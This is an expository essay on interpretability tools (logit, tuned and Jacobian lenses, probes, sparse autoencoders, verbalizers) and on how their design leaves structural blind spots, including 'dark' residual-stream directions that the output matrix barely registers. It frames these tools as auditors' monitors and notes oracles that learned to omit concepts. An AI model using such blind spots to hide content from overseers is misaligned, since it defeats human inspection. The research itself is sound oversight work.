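# What interpretability tools cannot see: how the choice of readout target creates blind spots

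## What is a readout target, and how can it create a blind spot?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A running model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn activations into something readable, such as a list of words, a yes or no, or a sentence. Auditors use these tools to look for things that don't show up in a model's answers, such as whether it has detected that someone is testing it.

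Every interpretability tool has a readout target, the thing its makers built or trained it to recover. The target may be the next word, a label, the activation itself or a description in words. Together with a few other design choices, the target determines what the tool can report and what it will miss, even when the tool works as intended.

### What a model keeps in its activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector of d numbers, the residual stream. In the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, d is 1,600. In Qwen3.6-27B, a recent open-weight model, it is 5,120. The model consists of a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2, 64 in Qwen), and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step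 as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention in that layer has added its output. Attention brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

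At the start, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The vector's contents in between are harder to determine. Researchers usually work on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. If φ is the direction for "Spanish", then the inner product φ·h measures how strongly the vector h carries that concept, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the model's behaviour towards Spanish. The whole vector is then roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since models also encode some things nonlinearly.

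A further hypothesis, superposition, is that models store many more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular, so concepts can share the space, though they interfere with each other somewhat. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, but if it is right, researchers can't read a model by checking its d coordinates one at a time and must choose which directions to look for.

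### The logit lens and its relatives

The simplest instrument is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. A model converts only its final vector into token scores. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector h from an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's own final rescaling. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this amounts to. The model's true output is the same expression with h replaced by h plus the additions of all later layers. The lens sets those additions to zero, so it displays the prediction that the model would make if it stopped there.

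The logit lens often gave sensible results on GPT-2. After the words "model with 175", the intermediate prediction was "million" and later layers predicted a comma, while the actual text continued with "billion". Nostalgebraist warned from the start that the lens shows only some of what is going on. Two later versions apply a matrix before W_U. The tuned lens fits this matrix to the model's final output. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computes it from average derivatives.

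Other tools do not read activations through the model's vocabulary. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label they choose, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them.

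### Four choices behind every reading

*A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (2026) points out that each method fixes some combination of representation, query, intervention and readout before it reports anything. A slightly different division, into four parts, is more useful for discussing blind spots. The access point is the layer, token position and component from which the tool takes its activations. The family of maps is the range of functions that the tool may apply to them. The third and fourth parts are the readout target and the report that reaches the user.

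| Instrument | Access point | Family of maps | Readout target | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Residual stream, any layer and position | The model's own rescaling and W_U, nothing fitted | Next token | Often the top token, or the top ten |
| Probe | Usually one layer and one position | Usually linear | A label that the researcher chose | A class or a score |
| SAE | Usually one layer, all positions | One-layer encoder, linear decoder | The activation itself, from few entries | Active entries with short descriptions |
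| Verbalizer | Vectors that the user selects | A whole language model | Text from its training examples | A sentence or an answer |

Content can drop out at any of the four.

The choice of access point, meaning where in the model a tool reads, can create a blind spot. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" as an example. At the token "Jordan", the model looks up what it has stored about the man, including basketball and Chicago. Nothing at that position determines which fact will be relevant later. The model then retrieves "basketball" at a later position for its answer. An auditor who reads only the last position should find basketball there, but has little reason to expect Chicago.

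The family of maps matters even when the position is right. Nostalgebraist imagined a model in which every layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily. A rotation destroys no information, but the logit lens would return gibberish because it has no adjustable part to undo the rotation. Real models have a similar problem. Belrose and colleagues found that on two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

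Activation oracles, a kind of verbalizer that answers questions about activations, provide an example of a blind spot created by the readout target. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents fine-tuned oracles that had learned to leave a concept out of their answers, even though it could still be decoded from their own internal states.

A tool's report can omit information that its earlier stages preserved. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". A table of the model's top guesses showed almost no trace of the input tokens in the middle layers, as if the model had discarded them. Nostalgebraist then used the same activations and formula to plot the rank of each input token, and the plot showed that the first "plasma" was well preserved.

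### Structural blind spots

A structural blind spot is a kind of content that an instrument misses because of its design, so more data or better fitting would not reveal it. Instruments also fail for ordinary reasons that more data can address. Averaging over more examples steadies the readings of a noisy probe, and more training data improves the direction of a probe that was trained on too little.

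The linear probe gives the cleanest example. It scores an activation by w·h, where w is its learned direction. Take any vector v perpendicular to w. Then

w·(h + v) = w·h + w·v = w·h

and the probe returns the same score whether v is there or not. The vectors that a linear map sends to zero form its null space, and for this probe the null space has d − 1 dimensions. In Qwen3.6-27B that is 5,119 out of 5,120. Ten times the training data would give a better w with a null space of exactly the same size. Of course, nobody expects a truth probe to report on the weather. The trouble starts when an auditor takes its silence as evidence about something that it could not have registered.

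*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the general rule. If an instrument gives different readings for two inputs, the model's representations of those inputs differ. But if the instrument gives the same reading for two different representations that the model can produce, identical readings do not show that the representations are identical. An instrument can therefore show that a distinction is present, but it can show that one is absent only if it loses no information about the representations it reads. Giving two vectors the same reading loses no information if the model never produces one of them, so the size of an instrument's null space does not by itself measure how much the instrument misses.

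Even a reader with no null space can have a blind spot if people see only a summary of its scores. Qwen3.6-27B has 248,320 vocabulary tokens and 5,120 dimensions, so the token directions of a lens may well span the entire residual stream. If they do, every change of direction in h alters some score, although the change can be tiny because W_U nearly ignores certain directions, the so-called dark space. But people read a summary instead of all 248,320 scores, and activations with different scores can have the same summary.

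Ranking can create a blind spot because a top-ten list is the same for every activation that puts the same ten tokens in the same order, whatever else differs. Finer summaries can also hide differences. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, measured a concept's visibility to a Jacobian lens by its percentile rank in Qwen's vocabulary, and noticed that ranks 1 and 25 differ by only 0.0001 on that scale. With a logarithmic scale, which separates the top ranks more clearly, the layer of greatest visibility moved by about fifteen layers.

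Requiring a readout to be sparse can also create a blind spot. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that only about 25 token directions of the Jacobian lens are meaningfully active at once, and it summarises an activation as a short nonnegative sum of such directions. That sum never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. It discards the remainder, which a long enough sum of token directions could rebuild.

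Some content also has no token of its own. Many models split numbers into single digits, so their vocabulary has no token for twenty-two. According to the invited review, such a model probably still has a direction for twenty-two when that number is an intermediate result in a calculation. The direction will raise and lower the scores of many tokens, but none of them stands for twenty-two.

### Present, readable, used

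People often confuse three questions when an instrument finds something or finds nothing: whether the information is present in the activations, whether the instrument can read it, and whether the model uses it.

The claim that information is present in a model's activations is weak on its own. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the complete input already constrains every later activation, so the activations contain no information that was absent from the prompt. They differ in the form that information takes and where it takes that form. A powerful enough probe may also compute a property itself from other information in the activations, so Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes and comparing their results with control tasks in which the labels are random.

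Whether information inside a model can be read depends on the tool used to read it. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B the same passages with different tasks, some of which required the model to identify the language and one of which did not. A single linear probe recovered the language in every condition, with accuracy of 0.575 when the task did not require it and up to 0.808 when it did, against a floor of 0.090. The language also became more visible in the Jacobian lens as the task demanded it more. An auditor using only the lens could have mistaken low visibility for absence. Sometimes the two cannot be distinguished. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens returns noise, and its inventors leave open whether those layers contain nothing of the relevant kind or the lens fails to resolve it.

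Use is the hardest of the three to establish, because a tool can correctly read information that the model does not use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

To find out whether a model uses something, researchers intervene: they change an activation during a run and see what happens to the output. They can add a direction, remove one, or swap one for another. Removing a probe's direction w means replacing h by

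h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves everything perpendicular to w as it was. For swapping, the Anthropic researchers offer a neat example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the Jacobian lens on the way, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When they exchanged the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became 6.

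In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features from a model to compare what a truth probe reads with what the model relies on. They split the probe's direction into SAE features and ranked these in two ways, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only in the probe and 1 percent for random features. When they repeated the test on five resamples of the data, the gap between the first two groups was smaller (10.5 percent compared with 5.9 percent), but the order was the same every time.

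A readout can show a representation the model isn't using for its current task, and it can miss information the model is using. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an example of each. When Claude read Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed Claude's answer when the question was which language the passage was in, but when the task was to continue the text, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. A second experiment used text with lines of fixed width. Claude broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some record of line length, but no number tokens appeared in the lens until the researchers asked for the count.

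Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour after an intervention does not show that the model ignores the information, since a second copy or another pathway may carry it. Something like this must be true of the failed Spanish swap, because a model that continues a passage in Spanish is using the fact that the passage is Spanish, in some form that the swap did not change.

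## What does a reader aimed at the output vocabulary leave out?

Every version of the logit lens ends by multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the token scores, or logits. If we ignore normalization, changing the vector by δ changes the logits by W_U δ. The size of that change depends on the direction of δ as well as its length, and for some directions it is almost zero.

### Directions that barely move the logits

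The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, finds these directions. It writes the matrix as

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V, written v_1 to v_d, are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Each one has a singular value σ_i, listed in Σ from largest to smallest, and a matching pattern of logits u_i, which is a column of U. The change in the logits is then

W_U δ = σ_1 (v_1·δ) u_1 + … + σ_d (v_d·δ) u_d

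A step of length 1 along v_i therefore changes the logits by a vector of length σ_i. If σ_i is a thousandth of σ_1, a step along v_i has to be a thousand times as long as a step along v_1 to shift the logits by the same amount.

Suppose a model has two tokens and three dimensions, and the rows of W_U are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.01). The state (2, 1, 0) gives the logits (2, 1), and the state (2, 1, 10) gives (2, 1.1). The distance between the states is more than four times the length of the first, but the probability of the first token only falls from 0.73 to 0.71, so anyone reading the logits would think the states were nearly identical.

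Now suppose a later layer adds coordinate three to coordinate two. The first state is unchanged, with logits (2, 1). The second becomes (2, 11, 10), with logits (2, 11.1), and the model picks the second token almost every time. So the difference that decided the output had barely affected the earlier logits. Real layers can also amplify such a difference, because they apply their own matrices to the residual stream, and those matrices can respond strongly to a direction that has almost no effect through W_U.

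The toy model has more dimensions than tokens, so some direction has to map to zero. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens. GPT-2 Small, for example, maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens, so its unembedding matrix could register every direction. But Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the matrix's singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions in an effective null space.

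Other models have no such obvious cut-off, so researchers pick one. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) takes the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values and calls them dark, after dark matter. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2, that is 256 of 5,120 directions.

### Entropy neurons

The first sign that models use these directions came from some odd neurons in GPT-2. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP layer, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the unit's activation. In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed that some of these vectors were unusually long but had little effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues independently found the same neurons and named them entropy neurons, because they seemed to control the entropy of the output, meaning how evenly the model spreads its probability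 over tokens. The vectors' length was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a long vector that did nothing should have shrunk.

Stolfo and colleagues traced the effect to the final normalization. This step divides the vector by a measure of its size, so adding length in a direction that W_U ignores shrinks all the logits toward zero. Suppose the toy model divides each state by the root mean square of its coordinates just before applying W_U, as many current models do. The state (2, 1, 0) then gives logits of about (1.55, 0.77), and (2, 1, 10) gives about (0.34, 0.17). The first token is still more likely, but its probability drops from 0.68 to 0.54. A model can therefore use a direction that W_U ignores to lower its confidence without changing its answer.

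To test this, the researchers fixed individual GPT-2 neurons at their average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it frozen. The two measurements differed substantially for the six entropy neurons but hardly at all for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed most of the effect.

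One of the six neurons appears to reduce overconfidence on repeated text. When a passage occurs twice, GPT-2 predicts the second copy with high confidence. Holding this neuron at its earlier average during the second copy cut output entropy by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been making the model less certain.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) briefly retrained GPT-2 models while replacing each normalization step with a linear one, which reduced performance only slightly. The entropy neurons in the resulting models were inactive, which is independent evidence that they work through normalization. The researchers also measured the error in direct logit attribution, a common shortcut that estimates a component's contribution to the logits by multiplying its output by W_U with the normalization scale held fixed. For the attention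 heads of the original GPT-2 Small, the estimates were off by about 49 percent of the true effect on average.

The logit lens includes normalization, so dark content has some effect on its output. That effect depends essentially only on the length of the dark vector, so two dark vectors with the same length but quite different contents flatten the prediction by roughly the same amount.

### The dark space as a place to park attention

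Cancedda reasoned that a model has to remember things that matter many tokens later, such as the topic or the language, ideally without disturbing the next prediction. The dark space seemed like a good place to keep them. To test this, Cancedda removed bands of directions, ordered by singular value, from Llama 2's residual stream and measured the loss on 405 English prompts.

The 13B model depended heavily on the darkest band. After an early layer, removing content that was dark with respect to both the input embeddings and W_U made the model write "The EA, a GS, the E, A". Removing the same number of random directions left it writing grammatical, if repetitive, English. When the darkest 5 percent was kept, removing a quarter of the other directions midway through the model raised average loss only modestly, from 2.47 to 2.74.

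Cancedda's explanation was attention sinks. An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the current and earlier tokens, even when none of them holds useful information. Models send the surplus to the first token, a marker that opens every text. Since a head copies information from wherever it attends, the first token should hold content that affects the next prediction as little as possible. In Llama 2 13B, one early MLP writes an almost entirely dark vector with a very large norm at that position, and the last few layers erase it.

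Cancedda also swapped the dark components between different texts at the same position, instead of deleting them. The first token, an opening marker, has the same vector in every text, so the swap changed every position except that one. The sharp dependence on the last 5 percent disappeared. It returned when Cancedda filtered the first token alone. Cancedda concluded that the dark space mainly serves attention sinks, but noted that the experiments covered only Llama 2 models without instruction tuning.

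### Shuffling the dark components of a text

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, returned to the positions after the first. They worked mainly with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both have 4,096 dimensions. The bottom 5 percent is 205 directions. They split each vector into a visible and a dark part,

h = h_⊥ + h_d

and never altered the first token, so any effect they found had to come from something other than its role as a sink.

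The researchers first tested copying, using 128 sequences that each consisted of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. A model normally predicts the second half almost perfectly by looking up what came next the first time. They then replaced h_d with the dark part from another sequence at the same position, over four consecutive layers, and rescaled the result to its original length. In Qwen, doing this in any window starting between layers 4 and 20 cut copying accuracy almost to zero, while Llama's accuracy fell less.

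To check whether the edit was just breaking the model, the researchers made the same edit on four collections of ordinary text. In most layer windows, the loss stayed close to normal and below that of a much smaller model from the same family. They also built a control from a band of directions in the middle of the singular-value range, just wide enough to do as much damage on ordinary text as the dark edit. The control left Qwen's copying largely intact.

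The second test used natural questions. The passages in NQ-Swap and ConflictQA contain a planted false answer. One passage, about the film *Crocodile Dundee*, names Gyanendra of Nepal as the lead actor instead of Paul Hogan. A model that follows the passage should assign the planted name a higher probability than the real one. Three other sets ask yes-or-no questions about cities, sports and celebrities without a passage, so the model has to answer from memory. This time the researchers shuffled the dark parts among the positions of a single text, again leaving the first token alone. The scores below are the share of examples in which the model assigned the target answer the higher probability, with the edit in layers 20 to 23.

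| Model | Test | No edit | Mid-range control | Dark edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| | ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| | Cities (memory) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| | Sports (memory) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| | Celebrity (memory) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| | ConflictQA (passage) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
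| | Cities (memory) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Sports (memory) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Celebrity (memory) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

When Qwen's dark components were shuffled, the model mostly stopped following the NQ-Swap passages, but its factual recall barely changed. The control had to shuffle 2,648 directions, more than half the space, to do equal damage on ordinary text, and it hurt recall more than it hurt the use of passages. Shuffling more dark directions lowered the NQ-Swap score further, to 0.76 with 32 directions, 0.63 with 64, and 0.37 with 128.

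The evidence from Llama is weaker. Llama's score on ConflictQA barely changed, and in some early layers the control reduced its use of the NQ-Swap passages more than the dark edit did. Shuffling also scrambles cues about word order, which may explain some of the damage in both conditions. The control matches the dark edit only in its effect on average loss, so the two edits may move the vectors by different distances.

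Shuffling the dark space made the remembered answer more likely, but it gave an equal boost to a third answer found in neither the passage nor the model's memory. Kuleshova and colleagues infer that the edit weakens the model's use of the passage, so the model falls back on whatever sounds plausible. The equal boost counts against the idea that the dark space suppresses the model's memory, since shuffling it would then be expected to favor the remembered answer.

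They then tried turning the dark part up and down instead of shuffling it. To turn it up by a strength α, they replaced h with

(1 + α) h_d + (1 − α) h_⊥

and rescaled the result to the original length. Both models followed the passages more often. Qwen kept the gain as α grew, while Llama's peaked at around 0.2 and then declined. Reversing the signs, which shrinks the dark part, made both models follow the passages less.

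These results are fairly consistent with Cancedda's, though at first they seem to contradict them. Cancedda judged the swap by average loss on ordinary text, and by that measure Kuleshova and colleagues also found little damage in most layers. Probably only a small part of the average loss depends on retrieving a particular fact from a passage, so a model can lose much of this ability with little change in the average. Cancedda's original idea, that the dark space carries information over long distances, now looks at least partly right for these newer models. How it does so is unknown. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that dark content steers which positions attention heads attend to, but they haven't traced the circuit.

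*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier hint of a link between dark directions and context. When the researchers disabled the entropy neurons in the last layer, models given prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" became slightly more likely to repeat the false statement. In Phi-1.5, a small model, 2.5 percent of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3 percent when the researchers disabled random neurons. The entropy neurons hold back copying, whereas the dark content in the middle layers supports it, so directions that are dark relative to W_U can evidently have opposite effects.

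### How much the output can reveal

The dark space contributes weakly to the logits. Kuleshova and colleagues found that the dark part at the last layer had 77 percent of the vector's length in Qwen and 58 percent in Llama, while its contribution to the logits had 11 percent of their total length in Qwen and 25 percent in Llama. Consistent with that contribution, swapping dark components in the last four layers broadly damaged both models' predictions.

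In principle someone with all the output probabilities can get the whole vector back. Let h now be the final vector after normalization, and let w_i be the row of W_U for token i. Softmax turns logits into probabilities p_i in such a way that

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j)·h

The left side comes from the output and the row difference comes from W_U, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for h, and d independent equations determine h. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* and use it to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's outputs. Along dark directions, small errors in the logits cause large errors in the recovered h. In the toy model, an error of 0.01 in the second logit would become an error of 1 in coordinate three, even if coordinate two were known.

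A model computes its output at a given step only from the final vector at that position, so the output can't contain any information about the activations that this vector lacks. That excludes information that earlier layers used and then erased, and information at other positions that the model has not yet copied to this one. Some of this information may show up in later outputs. Nazir and colleagues recovered 24 percent of the prompts given to Llama 2 Chat word for word from the probabilities at a single step, and 51 percent when they used 64 steps.

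Recovering the input text from the outputs is harder still. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) notes that recovery is possible in principle because different inputs lead to different internal states, but that no earlier method does it reliably from logits. The paper's search method recovers natural text of up to 17 tokens.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much survives on the way to the output. They showed pictures of simple objects to three models that accept images, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word." Then they trained linear probes to recover facts about the picture from the model's internal vectors, from tuned-lens readings and from the final logits. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

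| What the probe was given | Colour of the object asked about (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Final logits for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| Top final logits, twice as many as there are layers | 0.85 | 1.27 |
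| Top final logits, 15 times as many as there are layers | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The two logits that determine the answer contain almost nothing about the object's colour, but a few dozen more contain about as much as the best layer of the residual stream. Many of the questions included the colour, so some of this is expected. The probes also recovered properties that weren't in the question, though less accurately. But for two of the four properties the researchers tested in background objects, a probe on even the largest set of logits did no better than chance, while probes on the residual stream reached accuracies of 0.67 and 0.65.

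Much of what the logit lens seems to leave out is therefore still further down the list, as nostalgebraist found with the word "plasma". Here, recovering the colour from the small differences between those scores required a trained probe.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, divides the residual stream differently, into a small region and a remainder that is easy to confuse with the dark space. To define the region, Guda starts with the direction of the token the model is about to output and adds the directions along which prompts differ most. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the region has fewer than 20 effective dimensions in each of the 18 models tested, partly because the method limits it to 25 dimensions. The thousands of remaining dimensions have little direct influence on the choice of token, yet disturbing them disrupts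 generation. They are not dark in Cancedda's sense, because a direction in the remainder may strongly raise the scores of tokens other than the one the model outputs.

### Other tools can read the dark space

None of this makes dark content unreadable. W_U ignores certain directions, but a reader that uses a different matrix need not. Kuleshova and colleagues built a very simple one, the Dark Matter Ratio, which is the length of the dark part divided by the length of the whole vector:

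DMR(h) = ‖h_d‖ / ‖h‖

A high ratio suggests that the model is relying on the text it was given, so a low ratio can warn that an answer may not be faithful to its source. On a question-answering benchmark with Llama-2-7B, the ratio separated unfaithful answers from faithful ones with a score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same calculation scored 0.50 with middle directions and 0.52 with random ones. The ratio is a modest detector, and it measures only the amount of dark content, not what that content is about. Still, it gets a usable signal from directions that the logit lens plays down.

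Sparse autoencoders can also pick up dark content, because they are trained to reconstruct the activation itself. Missing anything large increases their loss, whatever its effect on the logits. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes dictionary entries that read mainly from directions that W_U maps almost to zero. Removing some of these entries changed the entropy of the model's output, which entropy neurons also affect, but others in the same subspace behaved differently.

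A reader can keep W_U and still account for what later layers will do. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the Jacobian lens does this by describing an activation in terms of its approximate effect on the final residual stream. In the toy model, including the later layer changes the second row from (0, 1, 0.01) to (0, 1, 1.01), so the state (2, 1, 10) reads as (2, 11.1), which is exactly the model's output.

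## How does the training objective change what a lens shows?

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) differ mainly in how researchers obtain the matrix each applies before W_U. This difference alone can make one lens show "Mars" and the other "red" at the same layer of the same run.

### Two ways to obtain the matrix

Belrose and colleagues thought it arbitrary that the logit lens sets the additions of later layers to zero. Those layers may add something substantial on average, so the researchers put a learned constant vector b_ℓ in place of the zero. They also found that the statistics of the residual stream drift from layer to layer. To correct for this they added a learned matrix A_ℓ, which translates one layer's directions into the last layer's. The result is the tuned lens:

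softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training starts with A_ℓ equal to the identity matrix and runs for 250 steps, over about 65 million tokens of text, while the language model itself stays fixed. Each step adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ_v p_v log(p_v / q_v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is zero only if the two distributions match. Each term is weighted by p_v, so a token the model is unlikely to produce next adds almost nothing to the sum, even if the model's reasoning depends on it.

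The J-lens needs no training of this kind, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. The researchers run the model on a passage of 128 tokens and pick one coordinate of the final residual stream. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a network, then gives the effect on that coordinate of a tiny change in an earlier activation, both at the same token position and at all later ones. Doing this for all d coordinates produces the Jacobian, a d × d matrix of derivatives. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 passages:

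J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over passages, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The lens reads an activation h as softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)). According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, each passage takes one forward pass and one backward pass per model dimension, so a model with 5,120 dimensions needs 5,120 backward passes for each passage.

The averaged matrix has a simple meaning. Let u be a token's row of W_U, and leave normalization aside. Adding a small step δ to the activation changes the token's score, on average over contexts, by

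u·(J_ℓ δ) = (J_ℓᵀ u)·δ

For a step of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along J_ℓᵀ u. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes, each token's J-lens direction is therefore the best single direction for pushing the model towards that token, to first order and averaged over contexts. A token ranks high in the lens when the activation has a large inner product with that token's direction.

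### Skipping ahead

Anthropic's researchers compared the lenses on a question that requires identifying Mars as a step towards the answer, "red". From earlier to later layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model onwards and ranked "Mars" lower, if it listed it at all. The researchers say the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output.

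The KL objective penalizes a lens for giving probability to tokens the model won't output. Suppose the model is certain to answer "red". A lens that splits its probability equally between "Mars" and "red" has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, while a lens that gives all of it to "red" has a divergence of zero. If the answer is at all predictable from the activation, training pushes "Mars" down.

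To measure the effect, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets included multi-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelt words. The researchers scored each lens by the highest rank it gave the concept at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worse than even the logit lens. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as one would expect of a lens that had learned to predict the next token.

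*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tests whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction found by either of the other lenses. Swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often, in all three Claude models tested. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's actual next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worse at this than the plain logit lens through most of the network.

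These tests measure how well a lens finds single-token intermediate concepts known in advance, which is the kind of content the J-lens's inventors built it to find. The tuned lens does better on questions that suit its target. Belrose and colleagues used it to follow how Pythia 12B's prediction developed from layer to layer, and fed those trajectories to an outlier detector. On five of nine tasks, the detector perfectly separated prompts containing an injected instruction from normal prompts.

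They also found that the directions that most influenced the tuned lens tended to be the ones that most influenced the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at one layer of a smaller Pythia model. The lens can still skip ahead when this is true. The Mars direction can strongly influence both the model and the lens, and the lens will still label it "red" if it leads the model to output "red".

The same objective can also produce quite different lenses. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained smaller tuned lenses for GPT-2 Small, whose learned matrix is the identity plus a matrix of rank 64. At the last layer, their divergence from the model's output was within 7 percent of the full lens's. Cutting an existing full lens down to rank 64 instead raised the divergence by 54 percent, so training at low rank had found a different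 solution. Averaged over all layers, the low-rank and full lenses gave the same top token only 70 percent of the time.

To save memory, they also tried an objective that compares p and q only on the model's most probable tokens, for example the top 256. The divergence at the last layer rose only from 0.043 to 0.054. But this version doesn't train the lens to score the remaining 50,001 tokens correctly, and an unspoken intermediate concept may well be among them.

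### When a derivative equals a regression

The review that Anthropic invited gives a more general explanation for skipping ahead. A regression makes the best prediction of the final layer from what the model represents now. If the model is representing basketball, that prediction includes everything that usually accompanies basketball by the final layer, including the results of later computation. A derivative measures what would change if the model represented basketball slightly more strongly. Such a small change doesn't trigger new computation, so a lens based on the derivative mostly shows what is already there.

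This is intuitive, but there is a theorem that limits it. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a result of the statistician Charles Stein to the J-lens. In one dimension the argument takes three lines. Let x have the probability density p(x), with mean μ and variance V, and let f be a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast. Integration by parts gives

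E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx

If p is Gaussian, then p′(x) = −p(x)(x − μ)/V, and so

E[f′(x)] = E[f(x)(x − μ)] / V = Cov(f(x), x) / Var(x)

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares line. For vectors, the same steps give E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹. So if the activations h were Gaussian and the final layer depended only on them, the average derivative and the regression would be the same matrix and would skip ahead equally, however nonlinear the model was.

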